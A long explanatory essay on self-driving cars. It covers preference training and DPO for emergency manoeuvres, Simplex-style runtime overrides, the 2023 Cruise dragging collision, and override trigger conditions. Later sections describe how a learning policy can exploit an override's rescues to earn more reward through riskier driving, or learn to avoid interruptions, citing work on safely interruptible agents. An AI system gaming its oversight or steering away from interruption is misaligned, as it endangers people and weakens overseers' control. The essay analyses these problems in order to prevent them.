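| Nineteen in twenty | 1.9% | 27% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With $\beta=1$, even near-unanimous agreement among raters barely changes what the car does, while with $\beta=0.1$, a two-thirds majority is enough to change it. An engineer who picks $\beta$ to keep training stable therefore also decides how large a majority it takes to change the car's behaviour in an emergency.

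Many planners follow their most probable path, so the car's behaviour changes abruptly when the probability of swerving passes 50%. Below that point, training has changed the policy's probabilities, but the car still stays in its lane every time. A planner that samples a path according to these probabilities would, at 51%, swerve in about half of all identical emergencies, which would be hard to defend to the family of a pedestrian it didn't swerve to avoid.

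Everyday habits change much more easily. Suppose the reference policy passes cyclists wide 30% of the time and squeezes past 70%. The wide pass then needs a reward advantage of only $0.85\beta$ to become equally likely. If four raters in five prefer it, even $\beta=1$ raises its probability to 63%, while the emergency swerve, with the same majority and $\beta$, has a probability of only 0.4%. Human comparisons are therefore better suited to correcting a common bad habit than to introducing a manoeuvre that human drivers hardly ever made. If a manoeuvre has zero probability under the reference policy, no reward can make the trained policy choose it.

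A low $\beta$ also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. Few recorded drivers swerved, so raters will have compared few swerves, and the scores for swerving will be unreliable. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives swerving round a plastic bag an advantage of 0.7, and the reference policy again gives the swerve a probability of 0.001. The car would swerve round the bag with a probability of 52% at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.4% at $\beta=0.5$. Rafailov and colleagues say that one of the main reasons for the penalty is to keep the policy close to the behaviour on which the reward model is accurate. Lowering $\beta$ until the car will swerve for a pedestrian is safe only if the reward model can distinguish pedestrians from plastic bags in situations that the raters rarely saw.

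### Skipping the reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is complicated and often unstable. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the comparisons directly. It starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\beta\log Z$$

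A policy that has departed from its reference thus implies a set of scores. It gives a high score to any manoeuvre that it has made much more likely. $Z$ is the same for both manoeuvres in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference. If $a_w$ is the manoeuvre the rater preferred and $a_l$ is the other one, the loss for the pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right)$$

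At the start of training, the policy equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the probability of the wide pass from 30% to 60% and cuts that of the close pass from 70% to 40%. With $\beta=1$ the loss falls to 0.25, but with $\beta=0.1$ it falls only to 0.63, so training continues to change the policy. A smaller $\beta$ therefore moves the policy further from its reference to fit the same human comparison.

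In tests on text, with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the usual two-stage method. But it has a weakness that matters for driving. Often each pair has only one human judgment, so the loss keeps falling as the two probabilities move apart, and no finite gap minimizes it. $\beta$ alone then no longer determines the final policy, which also depends on how long the engineers train it.

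DPO also produces no separate reward model for an engineer or regulator to examine. They can still recover the implied scores by comparing a path's probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference policy, but they need both networks.

### Where driving researchers get their pairs

Yang and colleagues call pair construction the central design choice in this kind of training, and warn that the policy may improve little if the pairs don't expose a real trade-off. For example, a policy would learn almost nothing from a comparison of two smooth, safe paths through an empty junction. Driving researchers have found several ways to produce pairs, and most involve little or no new moral judgement.

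Comparisons can come from moments when a human expert takes over from the car. *TakeAD* (2025) treats the expert's action as preferred and the policy's own output as rejected. Before using these comparisons, it trains the policy to imitate the experts in the same situations. This is a practical answer to the problem of a reference probability close to zero, because imitation makes a rare manoeuvre likely enough for the comparisons to be useful.

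#### Pairs from safety rules

In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made their pairs with a formula and a simulator. Their policy chooses among 8,192 fixed paths that summarise how humans drove. They first trained it on a mixture of similarity to the human driver's path and a rule-based score. The score is the product of a term for avoiding at-fault collisions, a term for staying on the drivable area, and a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort.

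They then drew 1,024 paths from the policy in each scene. The preferred path had the best combined score. The rejected path was the closest to the human driver's among those with a low safety score. This contrast teaches the policy to avoid paths that look human but clip a kerb or another car.

DPO raised the policy's overall score from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100 in a test where other road users do not react. Human drivers score 94.8. Using the lowest-scoring path as the rejected one, paired with the best path, raised the score only to 89.3. Shang and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ and added an explicit KL penalty to limit drift. In a simulator where the policy's actions affect what happens next, it completed 30.6% of the test routes, compared with 30.0% for the best other method.

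The rules settle the moral questions in advance. Progress and time to collision have equal weight in the score, and comfort has two fifths as much as either. The collision term also depends on fault, so it does not directly penalise a crash that somebody else caused. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula cannot capture every risk, and that the preferences can only be as good as the rules and the simulator.

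#### Pairs from a vision-language model

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human rater with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, which is an AI model that interprets images and text. The driving model proposes 12 paths for the next five seconds. Gemini receives camera images, an overhead drawing of each path, and the car's speed and route. It works through the scene step by step and picks one path. Pairing that path with each of the other 11 gives 11 comparisons per scene.

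Xu and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, tested the result on Waymo's collection of difficult driving scenes. According to *WOD-E2E* (2025), the collection contains 4,021 segments of situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Human raters scored three possible paths in a scene from 0 to 10, and a policy earns a high *rater feedback score* if its path is close to one they rated highly. The other measure is the average distance between the policy's path and the one raters scored highest.

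| Training | Rater feedback score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Machine-made pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated human path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then machine-made pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The machine-made pairs led to a higher rater score than the human ones, 8.16 to 8.01, but a worse result on distance. The higher score is only weak evidence of better choices by the machine, because the human ratings gave just three pairs per scene. When Xu and colleagues scored the machine's chosen paths directly, the paths got 7.30, compared with 7.23 for those the driving model already ranked most likely. This small difference suggests that having more pairs helped more than having better ones. A fair test would use the same number of human and machine pairs. Imitating the raters'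 favourite path also helped much more than the machine-made pairs did alone.

These preferences concern driving quality and safety more than moral trade-offs. Nobody asked the raters or Gemini how much danger a cyclist should bear for a passenger's sake. But some moral preferences enter anyway. One reasoning step is to identify hazards to the car, but no separate step covers dangers the car creates for others. In an example that Xu and colleagues present as an improvement, a jaywalking pedestrian has almost finished crossing. The earlier models hold back, while the new one takes a more "efficient and human-like" path. That may well be good driving, but preferring it also means deciding how much room and time to give a jaywalker, who had no say in the comparison.

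### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare moral choices in unavoidable crashes. Their network takes over when braking alone cannot prevent a collision. It can hold course, swerve left or swerve right, but it cannot brake or accelerate.

The Stony Brook University team wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. The format matches the CARLA driving simulator, but no car drove through the scenarios. Each scenario ends after the network makes one decision.

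A codebook gives every scenario two labels. The *utilitarian* label is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is swerving left in 100 scenarios, holding course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The *Kantian* label is always to hold course, on the theory that swerving uses people as a means to an end. The researchers' own formula for Kantian ethics is less strict. It is an optional penalty that applies only when a swerve hits a pedestrian, so it would permit a swerve into an empty lane.

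Two people with a college background who had never studied these ethical theories compared pairs of manoeuvres and chose the more ethically appropriate one. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a reward model on these choices. During policy training, the reward model's score had a weight of 0.7 and a set of built-in safety constraints had a weight of 0.3. The researchers trained the policy for two million steps and compared it with a version trained on the built-in reward alone.

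The policy reliably learned to hold course under the Kantian labels. The utilitarian results were very different, and this table compares them with what always giving the same answer would achieve.

| Policy | Agreement with the utilitarian labels |
|---|---|
| Always swerve right | 20% of all scenarios |
| Always hold course | 30% of all scenarios |
| Always swerve left | 50% of all scenarios |
| Trained with human feedback | 42.5% of test scenarios |
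| Trained without human feedback | 90.3% at its peak |

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the network learned its raters' values faithfully, and that those values were not utilitarian. They say the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over reducing casualties, and that the policy favoured self-sacrifice in about half of the scenarios. They connect this with *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing. Such preferences would be unsurprising, since most of the people Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed approved of sacrificing a passenger to save ten pedestrians.

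#### Whether the raters explain the result

The main difficulty with this explanation is that none of the three actions always represents self-sacrifice. Any of them could endanger the passengers, depending on the scene. Mbrice and colleagues never say which one does, so nobody can count how often the policy chose self-sacrifice.

Another problem is that the labels count only pedestrians. If two pedestrians are ahead, one is to the right, and a wall is to the left, swerving into the wall is labeled utilitarian because it hits no pedestrians. It is also the self-sacrificing choice, so a policy that sacrificed its passengers to save pedestrians would agree with the labels here. It could disagree only by choosing an action that hits more pedestrians, or if the codebook sometimes counted passengers as well, which its definition of the label does not mention.

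Inaction is easier to identify, since it plausibly means holding course. But the policy's choices don't fit omission bias well either. It swerved right in some of the 200 scenarios but never left, and someone who objects to redirecting harm should object equally in both directions. Unless the codebook made the left side systematically different in moral terms, never swerving left looks more like a training failure than a moral view.

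The score of 42.5%, or 17 correct answers out of 40, supports the same conclusion. If the test set had the same mix of labels as the whole set, the correct answer was to swerve left in 20 scenarios, and the policy got all of those wrong and 17 of the other 20 right. A policy that had learned to value heroism or inaction above casualties should have made mistakes across all kinds of scenario, but this one apparently minimised casualties fairly well whenever the answer was not to swerve left. The "about half" of scenarios in which it supposedly favoured self-sacrifice also matches the half whose label was to swerve left.

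Mbrice and colleagues report other signs of a technical problem. As training went on, the reward model's scores levelled off while the true results kept getting worse. They describe this as the reward model overfitting to noise in the human preferences, although they had already made its updates five times less frequent to reduce overfitting. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that the behaviour is not an artefact of model failure, because a reward model that has fitted noise has not faithfully learned anybody's values.

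The Kantian condition does little to rule out a policy that has collapsed onto a few answers. Its correct answer never changes, so a policy that ignored the scenario and always gave that answer would score 100%. Mbrice and colleagues recognise this and present the condition only as a check that training is stable, but a collapsed policy can pass that check.

The version without human feedback is a better control. It learned to swerve left when appropriate, so the scenarios and the policy network were adequate. The fault lay somewhere in the human feedback or the reward model, but this comparison doesn't show which. The gap between 90.3% and 42.5% may overstate the real difference, because 90.3% is the highest value during training and 42.5% is a test result. The 90.3% is also probably some kind of average, since no whole number of correct answers out of 40, 160 or 200 gives that percentage.

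Agreement with the labels is also a poor measure of whether human feedback worked. The raters did not know the codebook and had no reason to follow it, so if they disagreed with it, a policy that learned their values perfectly would get a low score. The right test is whether the reward model predicts the raters' answers on pairs it has not seen, which is why Christiano and colleagues held some back. Mbrice and colleagues report neither the result of such a test nor the number of comparisons. Even a table of how often the raters preferred each action would help. If they usually chose the left swerve when it spared the most pedestrians, their values cannot explain why the policy avoided it.

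The researchers could run another check without new raters by mirroring every scenario, swapping left and right in both the numbers and the comparisons, and training the policy again. A real moral preference would be mirrored too, so the retrained policy would not swerve right. If it still would not swerve left, the cause would be somewhere in the software.

Even a clear result would describe only two people, as Mbrice and colleagues say. It also would not show whether those people's judgements could displace learned driving habits, because the network did not start from a policy that could already drive. The training objective has no penalty for departing from a reference policy. The algorithm limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

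Adding such a penalty would make the left swerve even harder to learn. The researchers clip the reward model's scores to between −3 and 3 and multiply them by 0.7, so human feedback can favour one action over another by at most 4.2 points. If the prior driving behaviour gave swerving left a probability of 0.001 and holding course 0.999, and the built-in reward favoured neither, even the strongest possible preference could make the car swerve only if $\beta$ were below about 0.61.

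## Building an override beside the learned policy

Training on human comparisons has little effect on a manoeuvre that the reference policy almost never makes. An override can command such a manoeuvre regardless of the probability the policy gave it, because the override replaces the policy's command. But the car then has two sources of commands, which will sometimes conflict.

### One objective or a separate override

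A policy with the right values would need no override, since it would already brake hard, swerve or carry on at the right moment. An override changes the car's behaviour only when its action differs from the policy's, so beside a perfect policy every intervention would be a mistake. The override may also have less information than the policy, and could brake in lane after the policy has begun to steer safely round a pedestrian.

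No real policy is perfect, though, and a learned one is likely to be at its worst in emergencies. In *The folly of trolleys*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Roff (2018) argues that a car would have to practise a dilemma hundreds or perhaps thousands of times, in many variations, before it learned what to do. She mentions that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University let a flying robot crash more than 11,500 times so that it could learn simple navigation. Somebody would also have to define the right answer before training started.

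Learned components also fail in ways that nobody can list beforehand. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which changing a single pixel of an image drastically changed a network's output, and they treat such rare faults as inevitable. According to Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, engineers can't rule these faults out by proof either, because most methods for proving what a neural network will do can't handle networks as large as those in real use.

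A simple controller is much easier to check than a learned policy. Braking in a straight line depends on a few quantities, such as speed, delay and grip, so an engineer can prove that the car will stop within a certain distance. The proof doesn't have to include the driving policy. But it doesn't show whether the manoeuvre is right for the people in the scene.

This is a good reason to have an override, but also to keep complicated moral judgement out of it. A component that predicts six people's injuries and weighs them against each other is too complex to prove much about. The Ethical Decision Head has this problem because it is a neural network, and its failure to swerve left is the sort of fault an override is meant to catch.

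### Whether cars will face dilemmas

Some engineers think an override needs no moral judgement because a well-designed car won't get into a dilemma. David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, said in an interview that journalists and philosophers discuss dilemmas but engineers don't, because the car must never end up in one and never reacts too late. Volvo Autonomous Solutions also disputes the premise of such dilemmas, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026).

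The parked-car example partly supports Twohig, since at 40 km/h the car stops in time and doesn't have to choose between the pedestrian and the cyclist. Developers who work on speed probably protect more people than those who refine how the car makes that choice. But "never" is a design aim, and reaching it would make the car very slow. With the same brakes and delay as before, a car can stop for somebody who steps out 12 metres ahead only if it is travelling below about 44 km/h. At 3 metres, the limit is about 20 km/h. A developer who lets the car drive faster than that past parked vans accepts that it will sometimes be unable to stop.

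Roff objects to the way philosophers set up the dilemma. In the *trolley problem*, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The bystander makes one decision knowing exactly what will follow, whereas a car makes a long series of decisions from incomplete information. Roff expects most cars to use something like a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a model in which the car keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, updates those probabilities with each new observation, and picks the action with the best expected long-term result. She thinks the real moral choices are which objectives engineers give the car and how they settle conflicts between those objectives.

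Roff also reports that the philosopher Patrick Lin defends the trolley problem because an artificial case can isolate one question, such as whether the number of deaths matters or whether killing is worse than letting die. Lin adds that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to think about the answer, so they bear more responsibility for it.

Another defence is that every manoeuvre distributes risk, and a dilemma is only the extreme case. A car that moves 20 centimetres towards a truck to give a cyclist more room raises one person's risk to lower another's. If those risks grow from one in a million to one in two, the choice looks much like a trolley problem, but the cost formula is the same. This seems right, and Roff's model also needs a cost for every outcome. But engineers shouldn't necessarily set those costs by asking people about scenarios in which someone is certain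 to die, because people may judge a small risk to a cyclist quite differently.

The designers of an override can't avoid answering the question, even if they never discuss it. If the override always brakes in lane, it always favours a cyclist alongside over a pedestrian ahead when it can't protect both.

### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha, a co-author of *Synergistic Simplex*, pioneered the Simplex design for control systems. Musau and colleagues compare it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive for as long as the instructor can still step in. In a self-driving car it works like this:

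1. The *capable controller*, which is the learned driving policy, proposes a command. Nobody has to prove anything about it.
2. A *monitor* predicts where that command would take the car, and checks whether a simpler, verified controller could still keep the car safe from there.
3. If it could, the car carries out the policy's command.
4. If it couldn't, a *switch* gives control to the verified controller, which carries out the fallback manoeuvre.
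5. The monitor keeps checking, and the switch returns control to the policy once this is safe again.

The monitor has to look ahead because a fallback manoeuvre is useless if it starts too late. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue at 50 km/h and needs about 15 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 1.4 metres between checks, so the switch has to act while more than 16 metres remain. Switching too early is also a problem. Musau and colleagues point out that a car that always used the safety controller would be safe but might never complete its journey.

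The guarantee also holds only if the fallback manoeuvre can still work when it starts. When the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, it is already too late. Bansal and colleagues therefore include speed in the guarantee. Their verified component detects obstacles with lidar, and they can calculate how tall an obstacle must be to be detected with certainty at a given distance. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. To guarantee a stop, the override must therefore also limit the car's speed during ordinary driving.

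#### Layers and the return of control

Sometimes a car needs more than one fallback manoeuvre. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) put one Simplex design inside another. Their capable controller was a research planner from Mazda. The first fallback controller changes lanes and pulls over at a chosen place on the hard shoulder, and the second only brakes to keep a safe distance.

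Each layer has a different proven guarantee. If the other vehicles keep a constant speed, the car reaches the stopping place without a collision. If they change speed, the car may not reach the stopping place, but the braking controller still keeps it from hitting anyone in front, provided that nobody runs into it from behind.

In one simulation, the pull-over controller had begun to accelerate into a gap when a vehicle ahead braked. The braking controller took over and slowed the car in its own lane. Once the other vehicle stopped braking, the pull-over controller regained control, merged into the same gap and reached the shoulder. In another, where the vehicle braked for longer, that gap was no longer safe, so the car merged behind the next vehicle instead. None of the simulations ended in a collision.

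Returning control to the learned policy could make the car switch back and forth endlessly. To prevent this, Eberhart and colleagues make the condition for the policy to regain control stricter than the condition for it to keep control. For example, a car that brakes when the gap falls to 20 metres might return control only when the gap reaches 25. They also describe a counter, which leaves the fallback controller in charge after a set number of switches, and a timer, which keeps it in charge for a minimum period.

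Their proofs assume a road of parallel lanes containing only vehicles, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian between parked cars.

#### Cooperation between the controllers

Overrides traditionally take no information from the policy they are checking, since the policy could pass on its mistakes. This can make them very cautious. In an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, the verified component can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

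*Synergistic Simplex* lets the override use some of the learned system's outputs, provided they neither depend on the function the override checks nor feed into it. The override checks obstacle detection, so it may use the learned system's lane estimate. It may not use an early processing step that also feeds the obstacle detector, because a fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the override. Using the lane estimate, the override brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles elsewhere.

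Bansal and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator by making the learned policy ignore a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the policy alone crashed in all ten runs, while both override designs stopped the car every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, but the car finished only one run in ten with the older override, compared with seven in ten with the new one.

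Before taking control, the override can also send information back to the planner about the obstacle the planner missed and trigger replanning. Bansal and colleagues tested this separately in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its own lane.

These results show that sharing information can prevent unnecessary stops, but the safety claim depends on several assumptions, including that obstacles never move and that the lane estimate is always correct. If the learned system misses a pedestrian and places her in the wrong lane, the older override brakes, but the new one may only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues accept this slightly higher risk. They also say that lane and obstacle detection were independent in their test, but both came from a single end-to-end model, so one fault could plausibly affect both.

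An override can also prevent only the problems its monitor detects. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions that were safe at first but made it miss a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of its travel budget. A Simplex override that monitored driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car succeeded in about 44% of the runs. Using a monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its task raised the success rate to 73%. By the same reasoning, an override that monitors only collisions won't stop a policy from frightening cyclists.

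### Choosing the fallback manoeuvre

Engineers often say a fallback manoeuvre aims to reach a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading, because the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Another action may be safer for the people involved.

| Fallback manoeuvre | When it suits | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
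| Brake in lane | The danger is ahead and there is room to stop | A vehicle behind may hit the car |
| Swerve | There is no room to stop and the space alongside is empty | It moves the danger to anyone in that space |
| Pull over | The car can still drive safely but would block traffic if it stopped | It may cross a cyclist's path or move over someone on the ground |
| Stay put | The car has hit someone, or somebody nearby has disappeared from its sensors | It can block traffic and emergency crews, or another vehicle may hit it |

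Speed makes a large difference to the choice between braking and swerving. Suppose the car has a delay of 0.2 seconds, brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and can accelerate sideways at 5. This is roughly how much road it needs to stop or to move one metre sideways:

| Speed | To stop | To move one metre sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6 m | 7 m |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 12 m |
| 100 km/h | 54 m | 23 m |

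At low speed, braking is at least as effective as swerving and doesn't involve anyone alongside. On a motorway, a swerve may be the only way to avoid a collision. But if the swerve falls short, the car hits the person at almost full speed, whereas braking would at least have slowed it. A swerve is also harder to verify, because it depends on correctly predicting what everyone alongside will do.

Pulling over requires even more information, as the proofs by Eberhart and colleagues show. Stopping in place requires the least, but robotaxi companies have been under pressure to avoid it. San Francisco's fire chief documented 55 cases in 2023 of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews, and described some freezing at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. A stopped car can therefore endanger someone several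 streets away who is waiting for a fire engine.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres, causing severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators afterwards, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, combined their findings into a single timeline:

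| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crossing while the robotaxi is accelerating towards it |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's computer sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
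| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, reaching up to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | The computer detects wheel slip and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

According to a recall document published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a collision-detection component determined whether the car would pull over or stay put, based on factors such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this frontal impact as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error also contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move.

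Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car carried out its fallback manoeuvre as designed, but the manoeuvre was wrong for the situation. A proof that the controller could pull over without hitting other traffic would not have helped, because the danger came from a false assumption about where the pedestrian was. The car's own body hid her from most of the lidar, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car might have dragged her up to 30 metres if the wheel slip had not stopped it early.

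A rough calculation shows how certain the car should have been that nobody was underneath before it moved. Suppose dragging somebody has a harm of 0.8, and staying put for a minute exposes other people to a total expected harm of 0.002. Pulling over has the lower expected harm only if the probability that someone is under the car is below 0.002 ÷ 0.8, or one in 400. These numbers are invented, but no plausible numbers would justify moving immediately after hitting a pedestrian who had then disappeared from the sensors.

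Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. He also recommends that it wait briefly for a remote human assistant. In the Cruise crash, an assistant connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had begun to pull over 0.05 seconds after stopping. A rule that kept it still for ten seconds would probably have been enough. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged the decision to move so quickly.

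The collision also bears on whether good design can prevent dilemmas. Cruise called the first impact unavoidable in its statement. Koopman, using Exponent's analysis, replies that the car would have missed her if it had started to brake when she entered its lane. A human driver probably couldn't have reacted that fast, but Cruise and its competitors had promoted their cars as reacting faster than people. The car had also accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing its lane, because its learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Cruise commissioned both reports, so the details that reflect badly on the company are probably the most reliable.

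A careful override could still have missed the danger. The pedestrian was in the neighbouring lane until 0.78 seconds before the impact, and for someone there the rule in *Synergistic Simplex* would have released the throttle without braking. Bansal and colleagues don't claim to cover moving obstacles, but treating people in the next lane as a lesser concern fails when they are moving into the car's path.

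NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* records that pulling over when the car should have stayed put could increase the risk of injury. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software.

### What the policy learns from being rescued

Engineers can leave the override on while the policy trains. This gives the policy practice at resuming control after an emergency stop, a situation that recorded drivers rarely faced, but the override can also make the policy more dangerous.

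Suppose a policy earns 10 points for passing a row of parked cars quickly and 8 for passing slowly. A collision deducts 100 points and happens on 5% of quick passes but never on slow ones. Without an override, a quick pass earns 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 points on average, less than the 8 for a slow pass, so the policy learns to pass slowly.

If an override prevents 98% of those collisions and then lets the car carry on and collect its 10 points, only one quick pass in 1,000 causes a collision. The quick pass is then worth 9.9 points, so the policy learns to prefer it. The car now collides once in every 1,000 passes, whereas the car trained without an override had no collisions.

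A penalty for each rescue can correct this. The override intervenes in 4.9% of quick passes, so the penalty has to be at least 39 points before the slow pass becomes the better choice. But a penalty also rewards the policy for staying just outside the trigger. If the override acts whenever the car comes within a metre of a cyclist, passing at 1.01 metres incurs no penalty. False alarms would also penalize safe driving.

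In simulation, engineers can avoid both problems by scoring the path the policy proposed instead of the one the car took. When the override intervenes, the simulator also runs a copy of the scene without the override and scores the policy on that result. The quick pass is then worth 5 points again, however good the override is.

#### Learning that interruptions don't disturb

Interruptions can also distort learning in the opposite way, by teaching a system to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked which algorithms don't have this problem. They call a learning system *safely interruptible* if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

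They compared two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*. For example, suppose a car can take a main road worth 8 points or a side street worth 10, but an override stops it unnecessarily on half of its side-street trips, reducing their value to 2. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, so it gives the side street 10 points and keeps using it. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, including the forced stops, so it gives the side street an average of 6 points and learns to avoid it.

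Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa can be made so by learning from the action the policy would have taken without the interruption. One condition is that the system must keep exploring, so interruptions mustn't become too frequent too soon. If a car's override prevents every collision during training, Q-learning never gets evidence of what would have happened without it, so engineers have to turn the override off in some runs. They can do this safely only in simulation.

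The result is less directly useful for many modern driving policies because their training algorithms, like Sarsa, learn from the current policy's own actions. The car also shouldn't be completely indifferent to interruptions. It should learn to drive more slowly down a street where a stop was necessary, without learning to avoid streets where it was stopped unnecessarily.

#### Takeovers as training data

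Interventions can also serve as training examples, as the human experts' takeovers did in TakeAD. Engineers could use an automatic override's interventions the same way, but they would first have to remove the false alarms and label which component was in control. Without those labels, imitation learning would train the policy to copy the override's emergency stops as if a good driver had chosen them.

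Even a correct takeover often comes too late to show what the policy did wrong. If the override brakes 0.86 seconds before the car reaches the pedestrian, a policy trained on the recording learns to brake at that moment, when the car is already going too fast to stop. To teach it to pass the parked cars at 40 km/h, engineers have to correct the speed in the recording several seconds before the takeover.

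## Setting the condition that triggers the override

The trigger has to activate the override early enough to stop the car before an impact, and 0.86 seconds beforehand is too late. But activating it on every approach to a red light would make the car almost useless. Engineers can write the trigger as a function $T(s)$ of the sensed state $s$, which contains the car's speed and the position and movement of everyone its sensors have detected. The override takes control when $T(s)=1$, and the driving policy keeps control when $T(s)=0$.

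There are five main candidates for the condition:

| Trigger | $T(s)=1$ when |
|---|---|
| Time to collision | Fewer than a fixed number of seconds remain before impact |
| Safe distance | The gap to another vehicle is shorter than a formula requires |
| Safe stop | The policy's command could take the car to a state from which it can no longer stop safely |
| Last resort | Braking can no longer prevent a collision |
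| Expected harm | The override would prevent more expected harm than it would cause, by at least a set margin |

### Time to collision

A time-to-collision trigger needs only the gap and the closing speed. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so no single threshold suits every speed. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h can stop if the override acts at least 1.07 seconds before impact. At 100 km/h, the override must act at least 1.94 seconds before impact.

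A threshold of two seconds would cover both speeds, but it would also trigger the override during almost every stop behind other cars. Even a driver who brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, and stops two metres behind a queue gets down to about 1.3 seconds on the way.

The same trigger does not detect tailgating. Two cars travelling three metres apart at 50 km/h will never collide if both keep their speed, so the time to collision is infinite until the car in front brakes.

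### The safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) deals with tailgating by asking what would happen if the vehicle in front braked hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. For a car at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

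$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right]_+$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time and $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the most it might accelerate during that time. $b_{\text{rear}}$ is the least it will then brake, and $b_{\text{front}}$ is the most the front car might brake. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

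Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, $\rho$ is 0.2 seconds, and the other three values are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then 7.8 metres. If the rear car's guaranteed braking falls from 6 to 4 metres per second squared, the gap more than doubles to 16.3 metres.

Once the gap is too short, the rear car may accelerate by no more than $a_{\text{acc}}$ during its response time, and must then brake by at least $b_{\text{rear}}$ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car never reverses or brakes harder than $b_{\text{front}}$. They use a different formula for cars approaching head-on, in which the car on the wrong side of the road is expected to brake harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification to both rules,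 treating same-direction and oncoming traffic as separate cases.

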